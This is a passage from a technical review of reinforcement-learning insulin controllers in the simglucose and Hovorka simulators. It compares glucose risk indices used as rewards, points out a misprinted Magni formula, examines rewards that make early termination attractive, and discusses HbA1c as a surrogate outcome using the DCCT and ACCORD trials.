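where r_t is the reward, H_t is the entropy of the actor's distribution, which measures how spread out its choices are, and α sets how much that spread is worth. The entropy bonus keeps the agent trying different doses instead of settling on one too early. In testing, Fox and colleagues turn off the randomness and use the average dose.

Both networks are recurrent, so they read the four hours of data in order and carry a summary from one reading to the next. This suits them to recognizing an unannounced meal, because the evidence for it is the shape of the glucose curve over several readings.

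The danger score in the agent's reward is the Magni risk, a formula that penalizes low glucose more steeply than high. It contains no term for insulin, and Fox and colleagues point out that an agent trained on it could therefore use more insulin than necessary. They suggest that future rewards take resource use into account.

### Results against standard controllers

Fox and colleagues compared their agents with three conventional controllers. The first was a PID controller tuned separately for each patient. The second applied the basal-bolus formula and was given the exact carbohydrate content of every meal. The third combined the formula's meal boluses with PID control of the basal rate. They also trained an agent that controlled all insulin except the meal boluses, which were automatic. The table gives the median result over runs of ten simulated days, except in the last column, which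 gives the percentage of runs in which glucose fell below 5 mg/dL.

| Controller | Needs meal reports | Magni risk | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dL | Time above 180 mg/dL | Catastrophic failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | No | 8.86 | 71.7% | 1.98% | 24.7% | 0.12% |
| Learned agent | No | 6.50 | 72.7% | 0.73% | 26.2% | 0.07% |
| Basal-bolus formula | Yes | 8.34 | 71.1% | 2.60% | 23.9% | 0.26% |
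| PID with meal boluses | Yes | 8.31 | 76.5% | 3.23% | 18.7% | 0.00% |
| Learned agent with meal boluses | Yes | 4.24 | 77.1% | 0.00% | 22.4% | 0.00% |

The main result in the paper's abstract is a fall in median risk from 8.34 with the basal-bolus formula to 4.24 with the agent that receives meal boluses, which still requires a person to report every meal. For a fully closed loop, the comparison is 6.50 for the agent against 8.86 for PID, a reduction of about 27%.

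Most of the improvement comes from fewer lows. Without meal reports, the agent's time in range is only one percentage point better than PID's, and its patients spend slightly more time above 180 mg/dL. The tradeoff is clearer with meal boluses. The agent almost eliminates lows in the typical run, but its patients spend 22.4% of the time above 180, compared with 18.7% under PID with the same kind of boluses. Running glucose a little high to avoid lows may well be clinically sensible, and the Magni risk function also favors it. A researcher who judged the controllers by time above 180 would rank PID with meal boluses first.

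The abstract also reports that total time in hypoglycaemia fell from 4,610 days to 6. Each controller was tested over 90,000 simulated days. The 4,610 days is believable, since it is about 5% of the total and some patients did much worse than the median of 2.6%. The 6 days doesn't fit the detailed results. In a quarter of the runs using the agent with meal boluses, glucose was below 70 at least 0.9% of the time, which adds up to about 200 days in those runs alone. Fox and colleagues also give separate results for the best of the three agents trained per patient, and the same calculation for those gives at least 37 days out of 30,000. The agent did reduce hypoglycaemia greatly, but by less than the abstract claims.

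Lows also last longer in the simulation than they usually would in life, because a virtual patient never eats sugar to treat a low, so it continues until the insulin wears off. But the basal-bolus formula is a demanding comparison in one respect, because real people miscount carbohydrates and forget doses. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which people with diabetes spent 52% of their time in range, well below the formula's 71%.

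### Choosing a policy and testing it

An agent's performance can get much worse from one round to the next, even late in training. Fox and colleagues therefore saved the agent after each of its 300 training rounds and tested every saved version on ten days of validation data, with meals and sensor noise not used in training. They discarded any version that let glucose leave the range from 30 to 1,000 mg/dL and chose the one with the lowest average risk from the rest.

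This procedure affected safety more than most of the researchers' other design choices. When they used the agent from the last round, almost half of the test runs ended in catastrophic failure. When they chose the version with the lowest validation risk but skipped the first filter, nearly a fifth still did. With both steps, the rate was 0.07%. A policy can have an excellent average risk over ten days and still be close to catastrophic failure, and the lowest glucose it allowed was a better warning than that average. The final policy also isn't only a product of the reward, because the filter rejected some high-scoring versions on a separate criterion.

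Picking the best of 300 versions favours versions that happened to do well on their ten validation days, so Fox and colleagues ran the final test on fresh data. They also argue that such a test has to be large, since none of the twenty failures of the agents that had started from another patient's trained network appeared in the first twelve years of data. Those twelve years amount to 450 of the 9,000 runs in the full set. If failures occur at random at a rate of 20 in 9,000, a batch of 450 runs will contain one on average, but more than a third of such batches will contain none. Researchers commonly test a learned policy on only a handful of runs, which would almost never reveal a failure this rare.

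Run length also affects the failure rate. When Fox and colleagues cut the test runs from ten days to three, they counted five failures instead of twenty, or 0.05% of runs instead of 0.22%. Most of this difference comes from the shorter runs, because the rates per simulated day are close, at about one failure in 5,400 days for the three-day runs and one in 4,500 for the ten-day runs. A failure rate per run therefore means little unless the paper also gives the run length.

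Varying the training conditions also helped. Fox and colleagues changed the random meals and sensor noise every time they restarted the simulation. On seven difficult patients, agents trained this way failed in 0.15% of test runs, compared with 2.05% for agents trained on the same random sequence each time.

### Comparing scores across set-ups

Later researchers have built quite different tasks from simglucose. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) used it to study whether feedback from simulated human trainers speeds up learning. Their agent picks from six doses: zero, or 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320 times the patient's basal dose. Because the ordinary basal dose is not an option, the agent can supply background insulin only in pulses, such as a 20-fold dose once every twenty steps. At the highest dose, one minute of delivery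 supplies more than five hours' worth of basal insulin, compared with about 43 minutes' worth at Fox and colleagues' maximum.

The agent in this study receives the carbohydrate content of meals, the time of day and an estimate of how much insulin is still active, which Fox and colleagues' agent has to infer or do without. Its glucose input is much coarser, however. It receives only which of six bands the current reading falls in, and one band runs from 180 to 300 mg/dL. The agent can't distinguish a patient at 190 and falling from one at 290 and rising unless their meals or active insulin differ. Erskine and colleagues needed this coarse description because they used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every combination of situation and dose and can't apply what it learns in one situation to a similar one.

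Erskine and colleagues' best agent kept one virtual adult's glucose in range 88.6% of the time, while the median for Fox and colleagues' closed-loop agent was 72.7%. These figures don't show that a tabular agent with six doses performs better than a recurrent network, because the test conditions differed. Erskine and colleagues' agent knew about meals and received advice from simulated trainers, who took it from a basal-bolus controller. Their figure is also an average across 2,000 training runs, including early ones in which the agent was still making basic mistakes. Fox and colleagues' figure covers 30 patients, a third of them children, after training and careful selection, and their agent had no information about meals. Children's glucose seems harder to control, since Erskine and colleagues' best result for a child was only 54.4%.

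Comparisons within each study are more reliable. Erskine and colleagues ran all their agents on the same patients with the same doses, and time in range for the adult rose from 60.6% without feedback to 88.6% with it. This is reasonable evidence that the feedback helped in their task.

The simulator's name does not reliably indicate which version a study used. Erskine and colleagues used a package that implements the 2008 model, but they cite the paper in which Dalla Man and colleagues introduced the 2013 version. The "basal-bolus" controller used for comparison also varies between studies. Fox and colleagues replaced the carbohydrate ratios and correction factors that came with simglucose because their own worked better, so their controller is a stronger baseline than the one in the package.

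Studies also define failure differently. Timms et al., in *Comparing Deterministic and Stochastic Reinforcement Learning*, ran 1,500 test simulations for each of 20 virtual patients and counted a failure whenever glucose left the range from 40 to 600 mg/dL. A run that dips to 39 mg/dL and recovers is a failure by that definition but not by Fox and colleagues', because glucose never fell below 5 mg/dL.

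Some newer projects try to fix the settings in advance. GluCoEnv is another simulated diabetes environment, and its *Environment* documentation recommends standard benchmark settings for the patient, meals, sensor, pump and starting time. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports 72 experimental settings in a single simulator. To compare older agents fairly, a researcher would have to rerun them on the same patients and meals, with the same information and dosing limits.

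## Choosing a glucose risk index as the reward

A glucose risk index converts each reading into a danger score, and an agent trained on that score learns the formula's tradeoff between low and high glucose. Researchers usually base the reward on Kovatchev's index or Magni's. The two formulas look nearly alike, but Kovatchev's risk is zero near 112 mg/dL and Magni's near 139 mg/dL, and Magni's rises much faster at low glucose. These differences are large enough to change when an agent gives insulin.

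### Kovatchev's index

Low glucose becomes dangerous much closer to a patient's basal level than high glucose does. The simplest danger score, the distance from the middle of the target range (125 mg/dL), would rate 50 and 200 mg/dL as equally dangerous, although 50 is a clinically serious low and 200 is only slightly high. *Optimal regulation of blood glucose level in Type I diabetes*, which plans insulin and glucagon doses around a meal, gives this asymmetry as the reason for using Kovatchev's index.

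The index corrects for this by stretching the low end of the scale before it measures any distance. It starts with the natural logarithm, which turns 20, 70, 180 and 600 mg/dL into 3.00, 4.25, 5.19 and 6.40. On this scale, the point halfway between 70 and 180 corresponds to 112 mg/dL, and the point halfway between the extremes of 20 and 600 corresponds to 110. A symmetric scale needs those two centres to coincide. Raising each logarithm to the power 1.084 achieves this, because the four values become 3.285, 4.797, 5.964 and 7.476, and both pairs now centre on 5.381. Subtracting the centre and multiplying by 1.509 gives the transformed glucose:

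f(G) = 1.509·[(ln G)^1.084 − 5.381]

The range limits of 70 and 180 now sit at −0.88 and +0.88, and the extremes at −3.16 and +3.16. The risk is the square of this value, times ten:

r(G) = 10·f(G)²

The risk is then zero at 112.5 mg/dL, about 7.7 at both edges of the target range, and 100 at both extremes.

To score a whole record, researchers average the risk separately for low and high readings. For n readings G₁ to Gₙ,

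LBGI = (1/n)·Σ r(G_i), counting only readings with f(G_i) below zero

HBGI = (1/n)·Σ r(G_i), counting only readings with f(G_i) above zero

The low blood glucose index (LBGI) and high blood glucose index (HBGI) are both averaged over all readings in a record, so their sum is the record's average risk. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* calls this sum the Clarke risk index.

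A patient who spends half the day at 50 mg/dL and half at 250 has an LBGI of 11.3 and an HBGI of 11.2, for a total of 22.5. A patient who stays at 150, the same average, has a total of 2.9. The index therefore distinguishes patients with the same average glucose, and its two parts show how much of the risk comes from low glucose and how much from high.

### Magni risk

Fox and colleagues trained their agents on a risk function that they attribute to Magni, Raimondo and colleagues (2007), in *Model Predictive Control of Type 1 Diabetes*, which reports a simulated trial of a controller. With the constants that fit Fox and colleagues' description of it, the function is

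r(G) = 10·{3.5506·[(ln G)^0.8353 − 3.7932]}²

Magni's index follows the same steps as Kovatchev's: take a logarithm, raise it to a power, subtract a constant, scale and square. But Magni's constants assign equal risk to a different pair of readings. The risk is 25 at both 70 and 280 mg/dL, which are half and twice 140. This raises the centre of the scale to 138.9 mg/dL.

As a result, Magni risk is much lower at the upper edge of the target range (3.5 at 180 mg/dL) than at the lower edge (25 at 70 mg/dL), while Kovatchev's index scores both edges alike. A reading of 50 mg/dL has the same risk as a reading of 250 on Kovatchev's index, but the same risk as a reading of 400 on Magni's.

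Kovatchev's and Magni's risk functions differ more at low glucose than at high glucose. Both risks rise by about 21.5 points as glucose increases from 180 to 280 mg/dL, but as it falls from 70 to 50 mg/dL, Kovatchev's rises by 15 points and Magni's by 31.

### A misprint in the Magni formula

The formula above is not the one in Fox and colleagues' paper. Fox and colleagues print

risk(b) = 10·(c₀·log(b)^c₁ − c₂)²

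with c₀ = 3.35506, c₁ = 0.8353 and c₂ = 3.7932, and state that these values make the risk 25 at both 70 and 280 mg/dL. They don't. With the natural logarithm, the printed formula gives 553 at 70 and 1,087 at 280. With the base-10 logarithm, it gives 33 and 108.

A misplaced bracket and a repeated 3 would explain the whole discrepancy. Moving c₀ outside the bracket, so that it multiplies the difference between log(b)^c₁ and c₂, makes the risks at 70 and 280 both 22.3. Then changing c₀ from 3.35506 to 3.5506 raises both risks to 25.0.

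The bracket would matter a great deal if anyone trained an agent on the formula as printed. The printed version reaches zero at about 3 mg/dL and rises with glucose above that level, so lower glucose would earn a higher reward all the way down to 3 mg/dL. With the 100,000-point penalty for falling below 10 mg/dL, the agent's best policy would be to hold glucose just above 10. Fox and colleagues' results show that their agents did not do this. Their closed-loop agent had a median risk of 6.50, and the printed formula gives a value that low only when glucose is below about 5 mg/dL.

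The extra digit matters much less. It lowers every risk by the same proportion, about 11%, so the policy with the lowest total risk stays the same. It could matter only through a part of the objective that isn't scaled with the risk, such as the penalty for ending a run early. With a discount factor of 0.99, a patient who stayed at 10 mg/dL indefinitely would have a total discounted risk of about 40,000 with the larger constant and 36,000 with the smaller. Both are well below the 100,000 penalty for ending the run, so ending it is a bad choice either way. Soft actor-critic also weighs reward against an entropy bonus, but Fox and colleagues tune that weight automatically. The learned policy should therefore be nearly the same with either constant.

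Readers can't tell from the results alone which constant the code contains, since an 11% difference would be easy to miss. The stated risk of 25 suggests that it is 3.5506. Fox and colleagues have released their code, so anyone reproducing the agent can use the function from there instead of the printed version.

Other papers repeat part of the error. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* puts c₀ outside the bracket but keeps 3.35506. Its zero-risk point of 138.89 mg/dL is still correct, because c₀ does not affect where the risk reaches zero. However, c₀ does change the scores. A controller with a risk of 6.50 under one constant would score 5.80 under the other, and a reader could mistake the difference for better control.

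### Rewards without a risk curve

A time-in-range reward gives the agent 1 for each reading between 70 and 180 mg/dL and 0 otherwise. It matches a measure that clinicians already use, but it does not account for how far outside the range a reading falls, so readings of 20 and 181 mg/dL both earn 0.

A distance reward penalizes glucose readings by how far they are from a target, usually using the absolute or squared difference. The penalty is symmetric on the ordinary glucose scale, which is the problem Kovatchev's transformation was designed to remove. With a target of 108 mg/dL, a reading of 50 is 58 away and a reading of 180 is 72 away, so the agent would receive a higher reward for the dangerous low than for the high.

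The Glycemia Risk Index (GRI), introduced in 2022, draws on the judgement of clinicians. *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes* describes how researchers gathered two-week sensor records from 225 adults on insulin and had 330 experienced clinicians rank them. They then built a model to predict the rankings from seven standard measures. The formula, as *Impact of continuous glucose monitoring on glycaemic risk index in adults* gives it, needs only four of them:

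GRI = 3.0·(very low + 0.8·low) + 1.6·(very high + 0.5·high)

Each term is the percentage of time that glucose spends in a band. In mg/dL, "very low" is below 54, "low" is 54 to 70, "high" is 180 to 250 and "very high" is above 250. A patient who spends 2% of the time very low, 3% low, 15% high and 5% very high has a low-glucose component of 4.4 and a high-glucose component of 12.5. Their GRI is 3.0 × 4.4 + 1.6 × 12.5, or 33.2.

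Clinicians can plot the two components against each other on a grid with five risk zones, which *Exploring the Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Pediatric Diabetes* recommends for following a patient over time. A reward has to be a single number, so an agent trained on the GRI would lose the distinction between the components. The formula also caps the score at 100, and keeping the cap in the reward would create a loophole. A patient who spends 62.5% of the time above 250 mg/dL already scores 100, so more time there would not lower the agent's reward.

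The GRI and time in range usually agree. *Impact of glucose variability on the assessment of the glycemia risk index* reports a correlation of −0.917 between them, meaning that patients with more time in range tended to have lower risk. Most of that agreement comes from high glucose. The GRI's high-glucose component had a correlation of −0.944 with time in range, but its low-glucose component had a correlation of only −0.041. Time in range was therefore almost no help in identifying which of those patients were having lows. The GRI does count lows, but it reflects clinicians' rankings, and researchers have not yet established how well it predicts long-term complications.

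*GUIDE* defines its own reward because there is no standard one. Its glucose reward peaks at 100 points when glucose is 125 mg/dL and falls linearly to zero at 70 and 180 mg/dL. The agent loses 7 points for every mg/dL below 70 and 2 points for every mg/dL above 180.

*GUIDE* also scores the patient's recommended behaviour, because its agent suggests snacks as well as insulin. Extra terms cover the timing of meals and doses, actions during sleep, stability and repeated interventions. The designers put upper and lower bounds on each rule, partly to prevent the agent from exploiting it. They intend glucose to dominate the reward, but whether it does is hard to judge from the coefficients. An hour of perfect glucose scores 1,200 points from its twelve predicted readings, while the coefficients for individual rules run as high as 2,000. A rule's actual effect depends on its bounds and on the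 quantity that its coefficient multiplies.

### What each formula rewards

The table lists six scores at the same glucose levels. The first four are penalties, which an agent tries to keep low, and the last two are rewards. Each GRI value is the number of points that spending one percent of the time at that level adds to the total.

| Score | 50 mg/dL | 70 | 112 | 140 | 180 | 280 | Best level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
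| Kovatchev risk | 22.5 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 7.7 | 29.3 | 112.5 |
| Magni risk | 56.3 | 25.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 25.0 | 139 |
| Distance from 108 | 58 | 38 | 4 | 32 | 72 | 172 | 108 |
| GRI points | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 70 to 180 |
| Time in range | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 70 to 180 |
| *GUIDE* glucose reward | −140 | 0 | 76 | 73 | 0 | −200 | 125 |

The risk at 50 mg/dL is 2.9 times the risk at 180 on Kovatchev's index and 16 times on Magni's. Kovatchev's index and *GUIDE* both penalize 280 more than 50. *GUIDE* does so even though its penalty is three and a half times as steep on the low side, because 280 is 100 mg/dL above the target range and 50 is only 20 below it. Magni's index and the GRI penalize 50 more.

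The choice of reward affects how much risk of overshooting an agent will accept. Suppose a patient is at 180 mg/dL and a correction dose would usually bring them to 112, but might overshoot and take them to 50. An agent that minimizes Kovatchev's risk would give the dose if the chance of overshooting was below 34%. An agent that minimizes Magni risk would give it only if the chance was below 2%. With *GUIDE*'s glucose reward, the limit is 35%. An agent that minimizes distance from 108 would give the dose even if it were certain to overshoot.

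The time-in-range agent has no reason to dose in this example, because 180 already counts as in range. At 181, it would accept almost any chance of a severe low to get back in range. These examples are single decisions with only two outcomes, and a real agent also weighs what happens later. Still, they help explain why Fox and colleagues' agents, trained on Magni risk, had so few lows and spent about a quarter of the time above 180.

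None of these formulas penalizes insulin use. *Optimal regulation of blood glucose level in Type I diabetes* adds to Kovatchev's risk separately weighted terms for the amounts of insulin and glucagon used. Setting the weights requires deciding how much risk a unit of insulin should count as.

### Nine rewards for one agent

The most direct evidence on the choice of reward comes from *Controlling Blood Glucose For Patients With Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2020 study from Tromsø, Norway. The study compared nine rewards and kept everything else the same. The researchers used trust-region policy optimization, a learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. They trained on a single virtual patient from the Hovorka model, a simulator separate from UVA/Padova.

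The patient ate four meals a day, with random changes to their size and timing. An automatic bolus covered each meal, but its carbohydrate estimate could be wrong by up to 30%. The agent controlled the rest of the insulin, so when glucose was low, it could only stop the pump. The researchers ran the whole comparison at two bolus settings. The smaller bolus gave one unit of insulin for every 30 grams of carbohydrate, and the larger gave one for every 25.

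Five of the rewards treat highs and lows alike. They are the distance from 108 mg/dL, the squared distance, a bell-shaped (Gaussian) reward centred on 108, and two in-range rewards, one for 72 to 180 and one for 98 to 118. The other four give some special treatment to lows:

- The diabetes-specific reward rises to 1 at 108 mg/dL, is zero above 180 and falls to −100 for severe lows.
- A stricter version of it starts penalizing lows at 90 instead of 72.
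- The Hovorka reward, borrowed from a model-predictive controller, penalizes squared distance from a path back to the target. The path comes down gradually from a high and climbs quickly from a low.
- The last reward is the negative of Kovatchev's risk.

The table gives averages over 100 test runs of 36 hours each. The "low" columns show time below 72 mg/dL, and the first row is the fixed basal-bolus treatment with no learning.

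| Reward | In range, smaller bolus | Low, smaller bolus | In range, larger bolus | Low, larger bolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (basal-bolus) | 83.5% | 2.4% | 79.2% | 14.7% |
| Distance from 108 | 86.5% | 4.5% | 91.4% | 1.6% |
| Squared distance | 89.8% | 4.1% | 92.8% | 2.5% |
| Gaussian | 84.4% | 6.2% | 91.4% | 1.4% |
| In range, 72 to 180 | 86.9% | 6.7% | 92.0% | 4.9% |
| In range, 98 to 118 | 85.0% | 0.6% | 90.5% | 1.8% |
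| Diabetes-specific | 88.1% | 0.5% | 87.8% | 0.1% |
| Diabetes-specific, stricter | 83.6% | 0.0% | 86.9% | 0.2% |
| Hovorka | 89.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% | 0.1% |
| Kovatchev risk | 86.6% | 3.8% | 91.5% | 1.6% |

At both settings, the ordinary in-range reward led to more lows than any other reward, and squared distance was better even at keeping glucose in range. This is probably because the squared-distance penalty grows as glucose approaches the edge of the range and keeps growing as glucose moves further outside it. The in-range reward is the same at 75 as at 108, so the agent has little warning that glucose is close to a low.

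The Hovorka reward had the best balance. It nearly eliminated lows at both settings and kept glucose in range about 90% of the time. The two diabetes-specific rewards also prevented nearly all lows, but patients spent 11 to 16% of the time above 180 mg/dL with them, compared with about 5 to 6% with squared distance.

Kovatchev's risk did surprisingly poorly as a reward. The researchers group it with the rewards that penalize lows more heavily, but its results look much like those for plain distance from 108 mg/dL. The formula partly explains this, because it scores 70 and 180 mg/dL almost equally. The agent trained on it also did not achieve the lowest average Kovatchev risk. At the smaller bolus it scored 5.48, about the same as the basal-bolus treatment (5.50), while the agent trained on the Hovorka reward scored 4.61. At the larger bolus, three of the other agents again scored lower than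 it did. These results show that a sensible index can be a hard reward to learn from, which is a different problem from reward hacking.

The bolus setting mattered about as much as the reward. Larger boluses raised the time spent at low glucose from 2.4% to 14.7% under the basal-bolus treatment, but lowered it for six of the nine learned policies. One possible explanation for the decrease is that a small bolus leaves the agent to supply the missing insulin after the meal, which causes low glucose hours later, whereas a larger bolus mostly requires the agent to hold insulin back. A ranking of rewards at one bolus setting may therefore not hold at another.

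The study has only one virtual patient, and its standard deviations measure how results varied between test runs, not between training runs, so a difference of a percentage point or two could come from one lucky training run. The large gap in lows between the in-range reward and the Hovorka reward is more convincing because it appeared at both settings. The comparison did not include Magni risk.

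### Rewards that make early death attractive

Fox and colleagues compared Magni risk with time in range and with distance from a target. They report that Magni risk worked best and led to fewer lows, but they don't give figures for the size of the advantage. They also report that adding the termination penalty cut catastrophic failures from 4.2% of runs to 0.2% on six patients.

To address the same problem when retraining one patient's agent for another patient, they removed the penalty and instead added 100 to every reward. Each step the patient survives then earns a positive reward as long as the Magni risk is below 100, which holds from about 36 to 573 mg/dL. Outside that range the reward is negative, so an early death could still give a higher total reward, but a policy that already works should rarely take a patient there.

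*Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* tested a simpler solution. In its initial experiments, the agent earned 1 for every reading between 70 and 350 mg/dL, and the run ended if glucose left that range. The paper compared this reward with the negative of Kovatchev's risk with a termination penalty, using one child, one adolescent and one adult. The table shows the results for proximal policy optimization, a simplified relative of the algorithm in the Tromsø study, with only the current sensor reading as input.

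| Patient | Average run, simple reward | Time in range | Average run, Kovatchev risk | Time in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 234 minutes | 55% | 43 minutes | 93% |
| Adolescent | 618 minutes | 51% | 59 minutes | 94% |
| Adult | 556 minutes | 42% | 64 minutes | 95% |

The agent trained on Kovatchev's risk gave so much insulin that glucose fell below 70 within about an hour, and the run stopped. The researchers explain that ending the run spared the agent further negative rewards. It also kept more out-of-range time from accumulating, so the agent looks far better when judged by time in range alone. Time in range is a fair comparison only if the runs last equally long.

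A large enough termination penalty should have prevented this. The discount factor was 0.999, so a patient who stayed at 180 mg/dL, with a risk of 7.7 at every step, would accumulate a discounted risk of about 7,700. If the termination penalty were smaller than that, the agent would score better when the patient died early. The researchers object that the right penalty depends on how long a run is meant to last, which gives the designer one more number to tune. Their simple reward avoids this problem because it is never negative while the patient is alive. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the sign of the reward matters, but weak evidence against the shape of Kovatchev's curve.

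The simple reward had its own drawback because it gave the same value at 340 mg/dL as at 110, and the three patients spent 44 to 57% of the time above 180. The choice of algorithm also limited its benefit. With soft actor-critic, no patient's runs averaged more than 137 minutes under either reward.

The researchers later narrowed the rewarded range to 70 to 180 mg/dL and subtracted 100 points if glucose went below 10 or above 1,000. At the same time, they gave the agent less frequent readings, widened the limits that ended a run and switched to a recurrent network. Their final agents did much better than the early ones, but because all of this changed together, the improvement can't be credited to the reward.

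### A penalty for insulin

*An Improved Strategy for Blood Glucose Control Using Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Gu, 2024) used a reward that penalizes insulin. The agent chose from doses of 0 to 5 for one virtual adult in a modified version of simglucose. It earned 10 points for glucose between 100 and 150 mg/dL and lost 100 if glucose fell below 70 or rose above 200, which ended the run. It lost 1 point for glucose between 70 and 100 or between 150 and 200, unless glucose was already moving back towards the target. Each dose *a* also subtracted 0.1·a² points, up to 2.5 for the largest dose.

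Both agents that Wang and Gu examined closely learned to give the lowest dose nearly all the time. Their improved agent kept glucose in the target range for 85.6% of the test time, but almost every run ended when a meal pushed glucose above 200. Like the 2022 results, that percentage excludes what would have happened after each run stopped.

Wang and Gu attribute the small doses partly to the insulin penalty and partly to the agent's information about how much earlier insulin was still active. They also note that even the largest dose might not have been enough for a big meal, and that training included few such meals. The penalty looks too small to be the main cause, since the reward for a single step in the target zone is enough to offset the penalty for four of the largest doses. Training the same agent without the penalty would show whether it is the main cause, but Wang and Gu kept the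 reward fixed and varied only the learning method.

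## Whether HbA1c and other glucose measures stand for patient outcomes

All of these rewards are calculated from glucose readings, and researchers who judge an agent by its patients' health also use a glucose score. Patients care about keeping their sight and kidney function, avoiding severe hypoglycemia, living longer and spending less of the day on their diabetes. A simulator produces none of these outcomes, so researchers have to assume that better glucose scores lead to them. Drug regulators make a similar assumption, because blindness and kidney failure usually take longer to develop than a trial lasts.

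### Surrogate endpoints

A clinical endpoint directly measures how a patient feels, functions or survives. The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2023), a draft guidance on drug trials, counts severe hypoglycaemia as one, defined as low blood glucose that requires another person's help to recover from. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in place of a clinical endpoint because a treatment's effect on the measurement predicts its effect on the patient. For example, the FDA accepts glucose below 54 mg/dL as a surrogate for harms such as cognitive impairment and loss of coordination.

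A correlation with the outcome does not make a measurement a valid surrogate. Patients who visit the clinic often may have more complications, but cancelling their visits would not protect their eyes. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test, which comes down to four conditions:

- The treatment changes the surrogate.
- The treatment changes the clinical outcome.
- The surrogate predicts the clinical outcome.
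- Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

With Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the outcome, the fourth condition is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

If HbA1c meets this condition for eye damage, then once we know a patient's HbA1c, knowing which treatment they had doesn't help predict the damage. The condition is hard to meet because a treatment can also affect patients in ways that bypass the surrogate. Suppose two insulin regimens both bring HbA1c to 7%, but one causes seizures from low glucose. HbA1c would be a poor surrogate for seizures, even though it could still be an excellent one for eye damage. A surrogate is therefore valid only for a particular outcome and a particular kind of treatment.

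*Effect of a Multifactorial Intervention on Retinopathy in People With Type 2* shows how researchers check the fourth condition. It analyses a trial in which intensively treated patients developed less retinopathy (damage to the retina). After the researchers adjusted for HbA1c at one year and other risk factors, the hazard ratio between the two treatment groups was 1.02 (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.25), or almost no difference. Each extra percentage point of HbA1c was associated with a 31% higher rate of retinopathy. These results are consistent with intensive treatment protecting the eyes by lowering glucose, but they don't prove it, because the confidence interval allows for a modest effect by another route and the trial didn't assign HbA1c levels at random.

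Even when a surrogate is valid, researchers may not know how much it has to improve before patients benefit. *Development and standardisation of 'time-in-range' measurement for clinical endpoints in retinal diseases* uses the example of blood pressure. Even if lowering it prevents cardiovascular deaths, it is hard to establish how large and how lasting a reduction prevents a given number of them. Similarly, if a controller improves time in range by two percentage points in simulation, it may be unclear whether that is enough to benefit patients.

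### The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial

The best evidence for HbA1c in type 1 diabetes comes from the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT), which enrolled 1,441 people aged 13 to 39 between 1983 and 1989. According to *Serum urate and cardiovascular events in the DCCT/EDIC study*, the trial randomly assigned 711 of them to intensive treatment and 730 to conventional treatment. The intensive group used an insulin pump or took at least three injections a day, checked their glucose often and aimed for near-normal levels. The conventional group took one or two injections a day and aimed to stay safe and free of symptoms. About half of all participants had no retinopathy at the start, and the rest had a mild form.

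Median HbA1c was 7% in the intensive group and 9% in the conventional group, as Nathan (2014), in *The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial/Epidemiology of Diabetes Interventions and Complications Study*, reports. Clinicians convert HbA1c to average glucose with the formula

average glucose (mg/dL) = 28.7 × HbA1c − 46.7

which gives about 154 mg/dL for the intensive group and 212 for the conventional group. The trial's main report, *The effect of intensive treatment of diabetes on the development and progression* (1993), gives these results after an average of 6.5 years:

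| Outcome | Change with intensive treatment | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| New retinopathy, in patients who had none | −76% | −62% to −85% |
| Worsening of existing retinopathy | −54% | −39% to −66% |
| Small amounts of protein in the urine (early kidney damage) | −39% | −21% to −52% |
| Larger amounts of protein in the urine | −54% | −19% to −74% |
| Nerve damage found on examination | −60% | −38% to −74% |
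| Severe hypoglycaemia | Two to three times as much | Not given |

The organizers ended the trial early because the benefit was so clear. Random assignment makes it very likely that the treatment caused the benefit. *Practical steps to improving the management of type 1 diabetes* reports that the difference in HbA1c accounts for more than 90% of the benefit, so for these complications HbA1c comes close to meeting the fourth condition. The FDA calls HbA1c a validated surrogate for damage to small blood vessels, based on the DCCT and a similar trial in type 2 diabetes. It approves drugs that lower HbA1c without asking the makers to confirm later that patients had fewer complications.

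Severe hypoglycaemia, in the last row of the table, has no such surrogate. It became more common as HbA1c improved, so an agent rewarded only on HbA1c would be rewarded for the intensive group's results with no penalty for the extra episodes. Nathan adds that these episodes were not accompanied by any decline in cognitive function or quality of life. But severe hypoglycaemia is dangerous in itself, and doctors accepted more of it only because the reduction in complications was so large.

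After the trial, a study called EDIC continued to follow the same patients. The two groups' HbA1c levels soon converged, and *Vascular memory* gives the difference in the eleventh year as only 0.1 percentage points. Yet the patients who had received intensive treatment during the trial had 42% fewer cardiovascular events. Researchers call this lasting effect metabolic memory. Two patients with the same HbA1c today can therefore face different risks because of how well they controlled their glucose years ago, and neither a current HbA1c nor a ten-day simulation includes that history.

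### More deaths in ACCORD

The ACCORD trial (Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes) tested whether lowering HbA1c further would prevent heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. Its 10,251 participants had type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes insulin but responds poorly to it. Their average age was 62, and they had cardiovascular disease or a high risk of it. Doctors aimed for an HbA1c below 6.0% in the intensive group and between 7.0% and 7.9% in the standard group. The median levels reached were 6.4% and 7.5%, respectively.

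In 2008 the organizers stopped the intensive treatment after an average of 3.5 years, because 257 patients in that group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group. The death rate was 22% higher, with a confidence interval from 1% to 46%. Among patients whose eyes the researchers examined, retinopathy worsened over four years in 7.3% of the intensive group and 10.4% of the standard group. The doctors were in effect optimizing HbA1c, and they improved both HbA1c and retinopathy, for which it is a good surrogate, but survival got worse.

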